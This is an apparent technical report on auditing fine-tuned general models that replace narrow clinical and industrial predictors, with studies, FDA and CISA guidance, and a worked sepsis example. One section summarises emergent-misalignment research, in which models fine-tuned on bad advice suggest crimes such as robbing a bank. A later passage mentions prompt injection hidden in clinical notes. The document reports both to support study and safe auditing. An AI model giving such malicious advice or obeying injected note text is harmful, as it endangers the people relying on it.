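Predictions of death held up well, but AUROC for predicting admission to intensive care dropped by 0.266, almost to chance, with frozen features and by 0.180 with the fine-tuned model. Burkhart and colleagues suggest that death is much the same event everywhere, while admission to intensive care depends on local policies and free beds, which the records don't show. Local tuning recovered most of the loss.

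Full fine-tuning beat frozen features on all four outcomes in Chicago, the opposite of what Kumar and colleagues usually found. This is probably because the features were learned from a single hospital's data and did not work well enough in Chicago to be worth preserving. A "general" model may serve many tasks without having been trained on data from varied conditions, so an auditor should ask how many sites supplied the pretraining data.

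Local tuning made predictions of death and long stays worse. The local patients had first come to the hospital between March 1 and April 5, 2020, an unusual five weeks, and only about 150 of their stays ended in death. A hospital in this situation could use the locally tuned version to predict intensive care and ventilator use, and keep the earlier version for death and long stays.

A detector of unusual patients would have been little help here. It flagged 48% of the Chicago stays, compared with 9% in Boston, but the fine-tuned model ranked the flagged patients slightly better than the rest. Many patients may have looked unusual because the hospitals keep records differently. The first day of a stay produced an average of 97 codes in Boston and 405 in Chicago.

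Burkhart and colleagues did not run a narrow model on the same patients, so we can't tell whether pretraining made the drop smaller. *LLM4EHR* (2026) does include models trained only to predict death in intensive care. Its pretrained model beat them on the collection of records used for pretraining, and on a second collection after it was adapted to that collection. These results show an advantage, but not how the model would do if a hospital installed it unchanged.

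*Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (2026) concludes that health-record models routinely perform substantially worse when moved from one institution to another. It leaves open how similar two hospitals' patients must be before tuning an existing model works better than training a new one.

### Specialised and general language models at NYU Langone

*Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on five tasks at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. The models read a patient's notes and predicted readmission within 30 days, death in hospital, length of stay, the burden of chronic illness, or whether an insurer would refuse to pay. The researchers pretrained their own model, Lang1, on hospital notes and web pages. The version with one billion weights cost about $180,000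 to train.

Without fine-tuning, both kinds of model performed poorly except at predicting death, where the best reached an AUROC of 0.942. On the other four tasks, AUROC ranged from 0.366 to 0.717. The researchers then fine-tuned Lang1 and two general models, Llama 3.2 1B and a 70-billion-weight version of Llama trained on answers from DeepSeek R1, and tested all three on patients from 2024, more than two years after most of the tuning data. According to the paper, Lang1 outperformed the general models by 3.64 to 6.75 percentage points, but its task-by-task results show a smaller lead over Llama 3.2 1B on some tasks, such as 0.96 against 0.95 for predicting death.

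Jiang and colleagues also moved the two smaller models to intensive-care records from Boston:

| Task and model | New York, 2024 | Boston, tuned on New York records | Boston, tuned on Boston records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission, Lang1 | 0.77 | 0.664 | 0.677 |
| Readmission, Llama | 0.72 | 0.608 | 0.583 |
| Death, Lang1 | 0.96 | 0.837 | 0.855 |
| Death, Llama | 0.95 | 0.831 | 0.773 |
| Length of stay, Lang1 | 0.77 | 0.652 | 0.648 |
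| Length of stay, Llama | 0.73 | 0.616 | 0.552 |

Both models' scores fell by 0.10 to 0.12 on every task. Pretraining on hospital notes gave Lang1 higher scores in both cities, but it didn't make the drop smaller.

The researchers describe this as effective transfer, because tuning Lang1 on Boston records did little or no better than tuning it on New York ones. That description is partly fair, and some of the drop is probably because outcomes are harder to predict in intensive care. But Boston supplied far fewer examples, so a model tuned there may be able to do better than the last column shows. For Llama, a large set of New York examples worked better than a small set of Boston ones. When the researchers cut the New York readmission data to the size of the Boston set, the advantage disappeared.

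Local tuning also helped on a smaller scale. According to NYU Langone's *Creating Foundational AI Models for the Health System*, NYUTron, an earlier readmission model, did worse in Brooklyn than in Manhattan until the team fine-tuned it.

In *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), an overlapping group from the same institution, found that leading general models beat specialised clinical assistants. The two results are compatible, because web pages contain a great deal of medical knowledge but very little about which New York patients return within 30 days.

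General models from 2025 also did badly on such predictions elsewhere. In *ReMedi* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash, when asked directly which patients would die, predicted death for more than 99% of those who survived. More capable models have come out since, so these results are weak evidence about what the best current models can do without fine-tuning.

None of the comparisons at NYU included a conventional narrow model that uses vital signs and laboratory results, so they can't show whether Lang1 is better than one.

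### Medically adapted models against their base models

Developers often adapt a general language model to medicine by continuing its pretraining on medical articles. Jeong, Mani and colleagues (*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, 2024) compared each of ten adapted language models with the base model it came from. They chose the best prompt for each model separately because a prompt that suits the adapted model can make its base model look worse than it is.

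When the prompt included three worked examples, the adapted models did significantly better than their general counterparts in 26.7% of comparisons on questions about clinical notes and significantly worse in 56.7%. The rest were ties. After the researchers fine-tuned both models in each pair on the questions themselves, the adapted models gained an average of 1.6 percentage points on tests of medical knowledge but showed no significant improvement on clinical notes.

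Clinical notes are full of abbreviations and grammatical errors and don't read much like journal articles, so the result also shows what happens when the inputs in use differ from the adaptation data. The models varied a lot, though. In *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), an earlier paper from the same project, OpenBioLLM-70B never did significantly worse than its base model, while BioMedGPT-LM-7B did worse in 92.3% of comparisons.

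More recent models have done better. *Medmarks* (2026) tested six, including Google's MedGemma and Baichuan-M2, and found gains over their base models on most of its medical benchmarks. Baichuan-M2's average win rate against other models was 0.552, compared with 0.500 for its base model, Qwen 2.5 32B. Part of that gain may come from training Baichuan-M2 to reason step by step, which its base model doesn't do. A newer general model, Qwen3 30B-A3B, scored 0.559 on the same questions, although Baichuan-M2 scored higher on open-ended ones.

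Ordinary fine-tuning also improves scores on exam-style tests. In *Tug of Watts* (2026), it raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-14B from 74.7% to 81.0%. In *From Small to Large* (2026), MedGemma 27B answered 84.7% of 3,076 medical questions correctly. It scored higher than the larger general models Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3 but lower than Google's own leading general model.

These gains don't always carry over to patient records. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on tasks built from real clinical records. Two tuned models, MedGemma-4B and m1-7B-23K, gain a lot on medical exams but did worse than their base models on these tasks. The paper suggests that tuning data taken mostly from exams and synthetic cases don't reflect the complexity of real records. Hospitals should therefore ask for the base model's score on the hospital's own records, as well as the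 adapted model's exam results.

### Familiar exam questions with the answer removed

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested six general models on two versions of 68 medical exam questions. The second version differed only in that "None of the other answers" replaced the original correct answer. A clinician confirmed that this was then the correct choice for each question.

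| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Drop (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 84% | 9 |
| o3-mini | 96% | 79% | 16 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 62% | 26 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93% | 59% | 34 |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 49% | 37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 43% | 38 |

The medical facts in each question stayed the same, so a model that worked out the answer from them should have done about as well as before. The drops suggest that the models partly relied on recognising a familiar answer. Or they may have learned to avoid "none of the others", which is seldom right in exams. Both would be shortcuts, but the second would have little bearing on patients. No doctors took the altered test, so we don't know how much harder it is for people.

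The two models trained to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least. Today's leading models also reason and are far stronger, so they probably lose even less, but high scores on ordinary questions can't confirm this. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok-4 scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on unaltered questions from the Japanese medical licensing exam. Three of Bedi and colleagues' six models had also scored above 92% before the change.

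*Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities* (2025) extends this kind of test to multi-turn conversations, using GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and two sizes of MedGemma. Bedi and colleagues did not test any medically tuned model, so their results can't show whether tuning reduces or worsens the problem. A hospital can find out for its own model with only a few dozen questions and a clinician to check them.

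### Bad medical advice and harmful answers on other subjects

Fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves outside the domain. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on deliberately wrong answers to health questions. They did the same for seven other subjects, including law and car maintenance, with 6,000 questions in each. They then gave the models 44 prompts, many on unrelated matters, and counted answers that showed malicious intent or encouraged crime or unethical acts.

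Models fine-tuned on wrong answers in one subject gave many harmful replies on other subjects. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong training answers had a slightly stronger effect than absurd ones, and a reviewer is less likely to notice subtle errors. Models fine-tuned on correct answers to the same questions did not become harmful. Researchers call the effect emergent misalignment, and an earlier team discovered it by training GPT-4o to write insecure code.

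Wang and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing the model's internal features before and after tuning. One feature, which they call a "toxic persona", had become more active. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced harmful answers, and weakening it in the tuned models suppressed them. Text by someone who keeps giving dangerous advice probably resembles text by other malicious people, so training a model to imitate that advice may strengthen its tendency to imitate malicious people in general.

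Ordinary hospital notes contain mistakes, but most of what they record is right, and the mistakes don't consistently harm the reader. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers, broad misalignment depended on the share of incorrect ones. With data written by people, it appeared only if tuning had made the model slightly incoherent or the original model was slightly misaligned.

Other teams have seen the effect in smaller models. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) gives an example in which Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, after tuning on bad medical advice, suggested stealing from someone "to gain leverage". *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that OLMo 3 7B gave acceptable answers more than 95% of the time before tuning, but more than 40% of its answers were misaligned after tuning on wrong advice about cars, careers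 or education.

Tuning a model on bad data does not always make it misaligned on other subjects. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes models tuned on half harmful advice and half ordinary conversation. Neither Qwen3-8B nor Gemma-2-9B became noticeably misaligned on other subjects after tuning on medical advice, but Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers 18% of the time after tuning on risky financial advice. Wang and colleagues also found that further tuning on 200 harmless examples fully restored a GPT-4o model that had learned to write insecure code.

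Fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose can still weaken it on other tasks. At NYU Langone, Lang1 had an AUROC of 0.56 for predicting death before any tuning. Tuning it to predict insurance refusals lowered this to 0.30, so patients who died tended to get lower risk scores than those who survived. Tuning it to predict readmission raised the figure to 0.84. Tuning on all five tasks together worked well for Lang1 but made Llama 3.2 1B worse on each task than tuning on that task alone. A tuned model therefore needs testing on every task staff will use it for, including those the tuning was not meant to change.

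### Pretrained models on industrial data

The industrial counterparts of language models are time-series models, which developers pretrain on many kinds of measurements to forecast new ones without further training. *IND-Eval* (Haugland, Gulin and colleagues, 2026) tested three recent models on 187 forecasting tasks from nine public sources. The table gives each model's error divided by the error of a simple forecast that repeats past values, so a score of 1 means no improvement over the simple forecast.

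| Data | Chronos-2 | TiRex-2 | TimesFM-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-supply unit of a metro train | 0.409 | 0.394 | 0.354 |
| Flow of mixed fluids in a test plant | 0.754 | 0.957 | 0.617 |
| Electricity use | 0.680 | 0.723 | 0.699 |
| Offshore drilling | 0.915 | 0.899 | 0.924 |
| Average of all nine sources | 0.755 | 0.779 | 0.713 |

TimesFM-3 was best on average but worst on drilling, where none of the models did much better than the simple forecast. Scores differed by about 0.18 between sources and only 0.05 between models. An engineer therefore learns more from one test on similar equipment than from a model's place in a general ranking.

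Haugland and colleagues also examined how specialising affects a model's performance on other tasks. They trained small models on simulated data and tested them on forecasts for offshore wells with unstable flow. Making the simulated data more like the wells lowered the error on one type of instability from 0.703 to 0.668. But on a broad set of other tasks, the error rose from 0.794 to 1.137, worse than the simple forecast. Training on an equal mixture of both kinds of simulated data gave errors of 0.639 on the wells and 0.826 on the other tasks. These figures come from one training run per mixture, but they suggest that keeping some general data in training can protect a model's wider abilities, as ordinary conversation did for the language models.

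In *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Pay Off for Industrial Monitoring?*, Wen and Chen (2026) compared general models with narrow ones for fault detection. They used the pretrained model MOMENT without fine-tuning it, and fitted small models to data from the equipment running normally.

| Equipment | Model | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated jet engines | Small autoencoder | 0.957 | 0.896 |
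| Simulated jet engines | MOMENT | 0.731 | 0.308 |
| Sound recordings of pumps | One-class support vector machine, a classical method | 0.694 | 0.728 |
| Sound recordings of pumps | MOMENT | 0.550 | 0.589 |

On the engines, the models had to recognise when 30 or fewer operating cycles remained before failure. With alarm thresholds set the same way, the autoencoder flagged 82% of these periods and MOMENT flagged 8%. MOMENT's file was also about 10,000 times as large. MOMENT was slower too, but its 13 milliseconds per reading would hardly matter in a plant that records data every 30 seconds.

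The general models did better in buildings, where TimesFM 2.5 forecast electricity use more accurately than the narrow models that Wen and Chen fitted. When they added artificial faults to the meter readings, however, TimesFM detected them only slightly better than the narrow models by AUROC, and no better by AUPRC.

The narrow models had one advantage in this comparison, because they were trained on data from the target equipment and MOMENT was not. Fine-tuning MOMENT might close the gap. The tests also used the same kind of engine or pump for fitting and testing, so they don't show which type of model's performance would drop more if the equipment changed.

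*A Time-Frequency-Condition Multimodal Fusion Foundation Model for Universal Rotating-Machinery Fault Diagnosis* (2026) sets out a better sequence of tests for that purpose. The model is tested first on familiar data, then at new speeds and loads, then on new machines, and finally after fine-tuning on a few examples from those machines. For a fair comparison, a plant would run a narrow detector through the same steps, with the same examples and the same limit on false alarms. Neither Wen and Chen nor Haugland and colleagues did this with a fine-tuned general model, so their results don't show whether a general model or a narrow detector would work better on new equipment.

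## Deciding whether reliability evidence carries over to a fine-tuned general model

A hospital or plant that wants to replace a narrow model with a fine-tuned general one will seldom find a published comparison of the two under its own conditions. It does have the narrow model's record, and its managers may reason from that record like this:

1. The narrow model has had a low error rate in this setting.
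2. The general model will do the same task in the same setting.
3. The general model will therefore be about as reliable.

Reliability depends heavily on the model as well as the task, so evidence that one model is reliable doesn't necessarily carry over to another. In the jet-engine test described earlier, for example, a small autoencoder did far better than the general model MOMENT on the same data. The evidence is still useful for judging whether the task is possible. If a sepsis model predicts well from vital signs and laboratory results, those inputs must contain useful information about sepsis, and another model with the same inputs could in principle do as well.

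The two models may not be doing the same task either. A narrow sepsis model turns a fixed list of readings into a score. A language model may also read the nurses' notes and write a paragraph, and a doctor may then ask it what to prescribe. The reliability evidence for the narrow model doesn't cover such questions, because that model could not answer them.

### What a measured error rate describes

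An error rate is an average over the inputs a model happens to meet:

error rate = Σ P(x) · r(x)

Here P(x) is the share of inputs that are of type x, and r(x) is the chance that the model is wrong on an input of that type. The shares make up the operational profile, which is how often different inputs and conditions occur in a particular use.

Suppose a fault detector is always right while a plant runs steadily and always wrong during startups. A plant that starts up once a year, for about nine hours, spends 0.1% of the year starting up, so the detector's error rate is 0.1%. At a plant that starts up 20 times a year, the same detector has an error rate of 2%.

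*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Heidy Khlaaf, 2023) distinguishes random hardware failures from systematic software failures. Hardware parts can fail at random, so engineers can measure a failure rate for the part itself. Software fails because of a fault in its design, and only a change to the design will remove that fault. How often the software fails therefore depends on how often the conditions that expose the fault arise.

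Under IEC 61508, a functional safety standard, a plant can treat a component as "proven in use" and rely on its operating history in place of some of the usual evidence about its design. The component must have a restricted, clearly specified function. The history must cover the same version and configuration, in conditions identical or very close to the new ones, and include reliable records of failures. If the conditions differ, engineers have to analyse the differences and test their effects.

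Code that worked in one system can fail in another. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in 1996, reused guidance code from Ariane 4. Ariane 5 gained sideways speed much faster, which produced a number too large for the code to handle, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch.

A general model can't qualify as proven in use based on a narrow model's record, because the two are different components. The general model could build up its own record, but only while the model stays unchanged. That record would also have to include missed cases, which are the failures staff are least likely to notice.

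### The M-times bound

Suppose one unchanged model moves to a new setting where no type of input is more than M times as frequent as before:

P_new(x) ≤ M · P_old(x) for every x

Suppose also that the relation between inputs and outcomes is the same, so that r(x) stays the same for every type of input. Then

new error rate = Σ P_new(x) · r(x) ≤ Σ M · P_old(x) · r(x) = M · (old error rate)

With an old error rate of 0.1% and M = 20, the new error rate is at most 2%. The fault detector reaches this limit because all its errors occur during startups, which became 20 times as frequent. When errors are more spread out, the rate rises less. In the earlier sepsis model example, the share of patients in intensive care rose from 20% to 50%, so M was 2.5. The old error rate was 14%, which gives a limit of 35%, but the new mix of patients raised the rate only to 20%. The analyst could calculate the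 20% rate because the hospital knew the error rate in each group.

Using the bound also takes many more test cases than a local test. To show that the error rate in the new setting is below 0.1% when M is 20, the operator has to show that it was below 0.005% in the old one. By the 3/n rule, this takes about 60,000 cases without an error, compared with 3,000 for testing the model in the new setting.

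M is also hard to know. Intensive-care patients may be 2.5 times as common as before, while a small group among them, those with a recent transplant, may be 50 times as common. If the model does badly on transplant patients, the error rate could rise by far more than a factor of 2.5.

The bound doesn't hold if some inputs never occurred in the old setting, because no value of M is large enough. An operator who can estimate the share of such inputs can still get a bound by assuming that the model gets all of them wrong. If they make up 5% of cases and M is 20 for the rest, the bound in the first example rises from 2% to 7%. The bound also doesn't hold if the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, for example because sepsis is redefined.

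A different model has its own r(x), and the old model's record does not bound it, even if the different model is a new fine-tuned version of the same general model.

Comparing two models' outputs on the same patients can show how far apart their error rates could be, even before anyone knows the outcomes. If the models give the same yes-or-no answer for 97% of patients, their error rates can differ by at most three percentage points. But if 3% of patients have sepsis, the models may disagree on exactly those patients, and the new model could miss every case that the old one catches.

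### What an auditor can reuse

Much of the work of auditing the old model is still useful because it concerns the site and its staff. The limit on false alarms stays the same, since nurses can handle the same number of alerts whichever model raises them. The old error rate is useful as a minimum standard for the new model, but not as a forecast of its performance.

Test cases with carefully checked outcomes also carry over, and they are often the most expensive part of an audit. But a language model may have been trained on them. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, reports that the FDA lists this contamination among the weaknesses of public test sets. A hospital's private records are safer, unless the supplier used them for fine-tuning.

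Notes can also contain the answer. If a nurse writes at 3 pm that the team has started treating sepsis, a model that reads the note will easily "predict" sepsis. The tester therefore has to remove everything added to the record after the prediction time, including later notes about earlier events.

An auditor who knows how a site has changed in the past can recreate those changes in the test data. The new model may respond to them differently from the old one. A language model that takes the names of laboratory tests as input might correctly handle a new troponin code that the old model did not recognise. A new template for nursing notes would not have affected the old model, which did not use the notes, but might cause errors in the new one.

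Audit procedures such as silent trials and subgroup tests need little change. The old list of likely failures is a good start, but it will lack failures that only the new model can have, such as inventing a laboratory result. Khlaaf argues that failure modes and effects analysis, which Liu and colleagues adapted for their medical audit, is unsuitable for AI because engineers designed it for parts that fail at random. That is a good reason not to treat its scores as risk estimates, but even an incomplete list can help an auditor decide what to test first.

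### What an auditor has to measure again

| Old result | Why it no longer applies | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates | The new model makes different mistakes | Test it on local cases, overall and by group |
| Operating envelope | Nobody has validated the new model over that range | Test the old range again and add any new inputs |
| Alert threshold | The two models' scores have different meanings | Choose a threshold on one set of patients and check it on another |
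| Detector of unfamiliar inputs | It uses the old model's features | Fit and test a detector for the new model |

For numerical inputs, the old envelope shows where to begin testing. Notes have no minimum or maximum, so the auditor has to describe them by features such as type, language, length, age and author.

If a language model writes its estimate of risk as a number, many patients may get the same round figure, such as 20%, and the hospital then can't set a threshold that separates them. The probability that the model assigns to the answer "yes" usually gives a finer scale, but that probability also needs a calibration test.

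### Open-ended inputs, variable answers and supplier updates

Almost every clinical note is unique, so almost no future note will appear word for word in the test data. Testers have to group notes that seem alike and assume that the model treats them alike. The exam questions described earlier give reason to doubt this assumption, because replacing one answer option made some models much less accurate.

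A language model can also give different answers to the same input, because its engineers usually build in some randomness. Suppose it scores each patient every 15 minutes, and chance variation pushes the score of a patient without sepsis over the alert threshold 1% of the time. Over 24 hours, or 96 scores, that patient has a 62% chance of at least one false alert (1 − 0.99⁹⁶) if the variations are independent. A test that scores each patient only once would miss this. The hospital should turn the randomness down as far as the software allows and run each test case several times. When it calculates how precise the results are, it should still count five runs on one patient as one case.

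If the model runs on a supplier's servers, the supplier may change it without telling the hospital. Innolitics has proposed rerunning a fixed test every night to catch such changes. This doesn't require new outcome data, because staff can compare each night's answers with the previous night's. If an update alters one answer in 100, a test of 300 cases has about a 95% chance of including at least one altered answer. If the answers vary between runs even without an update, the hospital first has to measure that variation.

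A nightly test detects an update only after it has happened. National Law Review therefore advises device makers to sign contracts that require AI suppliers to give timely notice of changes, and to decide in advance which changes will trigger a new assessment. A hospital can ask for the same terms and can also ask the supplier to keep the tested version available.

### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

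The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) deals with these problems. The agency released this discussion paper on August 18 and invited comments until October 19. It is not guidance and sets no requirements.

The FDA has traditionally relied on testing software across a representative sample of its inputs and outputs. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the paper's warning that for generative AI "the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large". The agency is considering an approach modelled on how medicine evaluates doctors, who also can't be tested on every patient they will see.

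The amount of evidence required would depend on how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. According to Innolitics, the paper gives a low rank to advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash and a high rank to advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care, even though the software only gives information in the chest pain case. Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make software less directive if it directs a patient to act.

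The FDA calls its approach a competency assessment, made up of benchmarking and clinical confirmation. Benchmarking uses standard tests to check whether the device behaves safely, can do its clinical task and keeps performing when conditions vary. The tests might check whether it recognises an emergency in time, stays within its purpose when a user tries to manipulate it, and answers consistently when a question is reworded. Devices that plan and carry out several steps would face further tests.

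The maker would then carry out clinical confirmation in real or realistic use. Innolitics lists five approaches, in increasing order of rigour:

| Approach | What happens |
|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The device runs on past patients' data |
| Shadow deployment | It runs on current patients, but staff don't see its output |
| Standardised patients | Trained actors play patients |
| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge its answers on real cases |
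| Prospective study | Researchers follow patients, and may assign them to groups at random |

Shadow deployment is another name for the silent trial. Lenz (2026) observes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that benchmarking and confirmation are essentially verification and validation, which device makers already do.

The FDA would evaluate the finished device as people will use it, not just the general model inside. The law firm WSGR concludes in *FDA Introduces a Potential Review Architecture for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that test results for the general model alone are unlikely to be enough, because prompts, added documents, safeguards and the user interface all affect performance. So evidence about a general model may not fully carry over to a device built on it, and a narrow model's record is even weaker evidence about that device.

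A doctor who can answer exam questions usually has other abilities that the exam doesn't test, such as noticing that a laboratory result makes no sense. A language model with the same score may lack these abilities. Good benchmark results are therefore a reason to go on to clinical confirmation, but can't replace it.

The paper also raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Makers could repeat the benchmarks, have independent clinicians review samples of real answers, and look for falling performance. Whether this is a good exchange depends partly on how soon errors show up. A clinician can spot a wrong drug dose in a sample the next day. But when outcomes take weeks to arrive, as with the outpatient system described earlier, a device could give many wrong answers before anyone notices.

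The developer of a general model could also voluntarily file confidential information about it with the FDA, for device makers to refer to in their applications. Innolitics reports that the FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose".

### Responses to the FDA

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Innolitics supports exchanging premarket evidence for monitoring, arguing that a premarket study tests only one version of the model at one moment and can bankrupt a small company. Innolitics helps companies through FDA review, so it has an interest in the outcome. Lenz, who also advises device makers, notes that the FDA has been reluctant to make this exchange in practice, and suggests that if it does so for generative AI, it might for other types of device too.

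The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which represents businesses including device makers and AI developers, objects to the idea of general "competency". It wants tests of specific tasks under a defined intended use, to show where a system is reliable and where it isn't. This is close to how an auditor treats a narrow model. The Chamber also asks for clear criteria for placing a device on the risk scales, because two companies could otherwise describe similar products differently.

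Lenz points out a more basic gap, which is that the FDA doesn't discuss how to specify what a device must do when its answers vary. Makers normally derive their pass marks from such a specification. A hospital buying a language model faces the same problem. It needs a requirement it can check, such as "catches 80% of sepsis cases with at most seven alerts a day", rather than "gives helpful answers about sepsis".

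Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are still looser than they should be. Owens thinks suppliers are responsible for keeping their products working well but don't always do so.

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA hasn't said how much evidence each level of risk would require, and that formal policy could be months or years away. For now, a hospital has to set its own standard. Congress may act in the meantime, and ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* describes a draft that would let the FDA review software changes on a rolling basis.

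### Language models in industrial plants

Advice for industrial operators is more definite. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment. One reason is that the models can invent plausible but false information. The guidance is voluntary, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote it with other American agencies and partners in six allied countries.

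The guidance divides a plant into levels, from sensors and local controllers up to the business offices. Conventional predictive models typically run on or near the equipment, where they detect faults or predict when maintenance is needed. Language models typically run in the offices, perhaps on data exported from the plant. At the rolling mill, a small model could monitor the bearings while a language model summarises maintenance reports. The agencies prefer systems that send data out of the plant without giving the AI a permanent connection back in.

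A language model used in an office can still cause harm. If it outputs a false date for the last bearing replacement, an engineer may put off the next one, so the engineer should check such facts against the original record.

A plant might also acquire a language model without asking for one, because equipment makers increasingly build AI into their products. CISA and its partners advise operators to demand details of these features and the ability to switch them off. Suppliers should also tell operators if they find signs that the AI can give improper advice. The operator should set performance limits below which the plant returns to a system without AI.

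The agencies' advice against letting language models make safety decisions is a judgement, since they don't cite failure rates for these models in plants. It seems reasonable because a safety function can require hundreds of realistic tests without a failure, and a supplier's update could mean starting again. A narrow model's good record would not reduce the number of tests needed.

### Khlaaf's argument about undefined operating domains

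Khlaaf argues that most assessments of AI cover a system's general properties but not where people will use it. General models have no defined operating envelope, and they have so many possible uses, each with its own risks, that evaluating their safety becomes "intractable". Aviation regulators, by comparison, certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no certificate for a "generic" vehicle.

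Auditors can still assess a general model in a particular use. Khlaaf proposes a separate risk assessment for each intended use, based on an operational design domain, a term from self-driving cars for the conditions in which a system should work properly. The description would cover the application, the people involved, how data enter and leave the system, the groups it might harm and the assets at risk. A language model that summarises discharge letters and predicts sepsis would need two assessments.

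*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) makes a related distinction between "downstream" and "upstream" safety. Traditional safety engineers work downstream, assessing a system in its context of use. Work on large general models usually concerns upstream questions that don't depend on one application, such as whether the model will explain how to make a bomb. A hospital can learn little from an upstream test about whether a model will miss sepsis cases. But upstream problems can affect a hospital too, as when fine-tuning on bad medical advice makes a model give harmful answers on other subjects.

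An operating domain is hard to write down because, as Ryan and McDermid (2024) point out in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, the description rests on human understanding of what varies. In the Scottish mammography study, the software version of the X-ray machines mattered a great deal, and few people would have listed it beforehand. The description therefore needs updating as the operator finds new causes of failure.

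Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that governments have not yet agreed on this for AI, whereas nuclear and other safety-critical systems have established limits. Until governments agree, a hospital can compare a new model with the old one and with care that uses no model.

### Restricting what the model can do

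An operator can give a general model a defined domain by restricting how people use it. For sepsis, the software could collect a fixed set of readings and recent notes every hour, ask the model one fixed question and keep only a probability. Staff would see a score and have no chat window. If nobody changes the model, the question or the settings, the system does one task with one kind of output. An auditor can then treat it as a narrow model, even though it contains a general one, and use the same tests as before. Existing standards also fit it better, because most AI risk standards predate general models and concern narrow ones, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes.

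The FDA may already have cleared a product of this kind. Innolitics reports that in December 2025 the agency cleared a tool from UpDoc in which a language model handles the conversation around a fixed protocol, under a clinician's supervision. Yet a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not authorised any device enabled by generative AI. Perhaps the government doesn't count a device whose core is a fixed protocol, but neither account explains the discrepancy.

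A model with restricted output can still receive unexpected notes. A doctor may paste in a letter from another hospital in an unfamiliar format. Text in a note could also act as an instruction to the model, by accident or because an attacker put it there. CISA lists this problem, called prompt injection, among the security risks. The auditor should add both kinds of note to the test cases.

The restrictions also remove much of the flexibility that made a general model attractive, leaving mainly its ability to read text. A hospital should check whether reading the notes improves predictions enough to justify the extra cost and testing, since a narrow model may do as well without them.

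### Replacing a sepsis model

Suppose a hospital uses a narrow model to predict sepsis in adults on its general wards. The model catches 80% of cases and raises false alerts for 10% of patients without sepsis. A supplier offers a language model fine-tuned on notes from other hospitals, and argues that it should do at least as well because sepsis prediction already works on these wards.

The hospital first checks that the FDA has cleared the new product for this use. It then restricts the product to a single score, fixes the version, and sets its requirements before seeing any results. The new model must catch at least 80% of cases overall, do no more than five percentage points worse than the old model in any major group, and raise at most seven alerts a day.

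Last year's records contain 20,000 admissions, of which 600 involved sepsis. The fine-tuning used none of these records. The hospital uses the first half to choose a threshold for the new model and the second half to compare the two models. In the second half, each model flags 1,210 of 10,000 admissions, or between six and seven a day.

| Patients with sepsis | Number | Caught by old model | Caught by new model |
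|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 240 | 192 (80%) | 222 (93%) |
| Surgical | 60 | 48 (80%) | 39 (65%) |
| All | 300 | 240 (80%) | 261 (87%) |

Overall, the new model catches 36 cases that the old one misses and misses 15 that the old one catches. This is an advantage of seven percentage points (95% confidence interval about 2 to 12). If the hospital had assumed the new model would be about as reliable as the old one, it would have expected 80% everywhere, which is too low for medical patients and much too high for surgical ones.

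Among surgical patients, the new model misses 12 cases that the old one catches and catches 3 that the old one misses. If the models were equally good for these patients, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time. The hospital has compared several groups, so it treats the result as a suspicion to check. A doctor reads the 12 records and finds that surgeons often write their notes in the evening, so the language model has little text to work with during the day.

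The old model's alerts were live when staff made these records, which could distort the comparison in either direction. The hospital repeats the comparison on records from before it installed the old model and finds a similar pattern.

The next test is a three-month silent trial in winter, with 5,000 admissions and 150 sepsis cases. Staff still see the old model's alerts, so the comparison is again imperfect. The new model stays within seven alerts a day. It catches 109 of 120 medical cases, compared with 96 for the old model, but only 19 of 30 surgical cases, compared with 24. The surgical result alone is imprecise, but it is consistent with the first test and the explanation about late notes.

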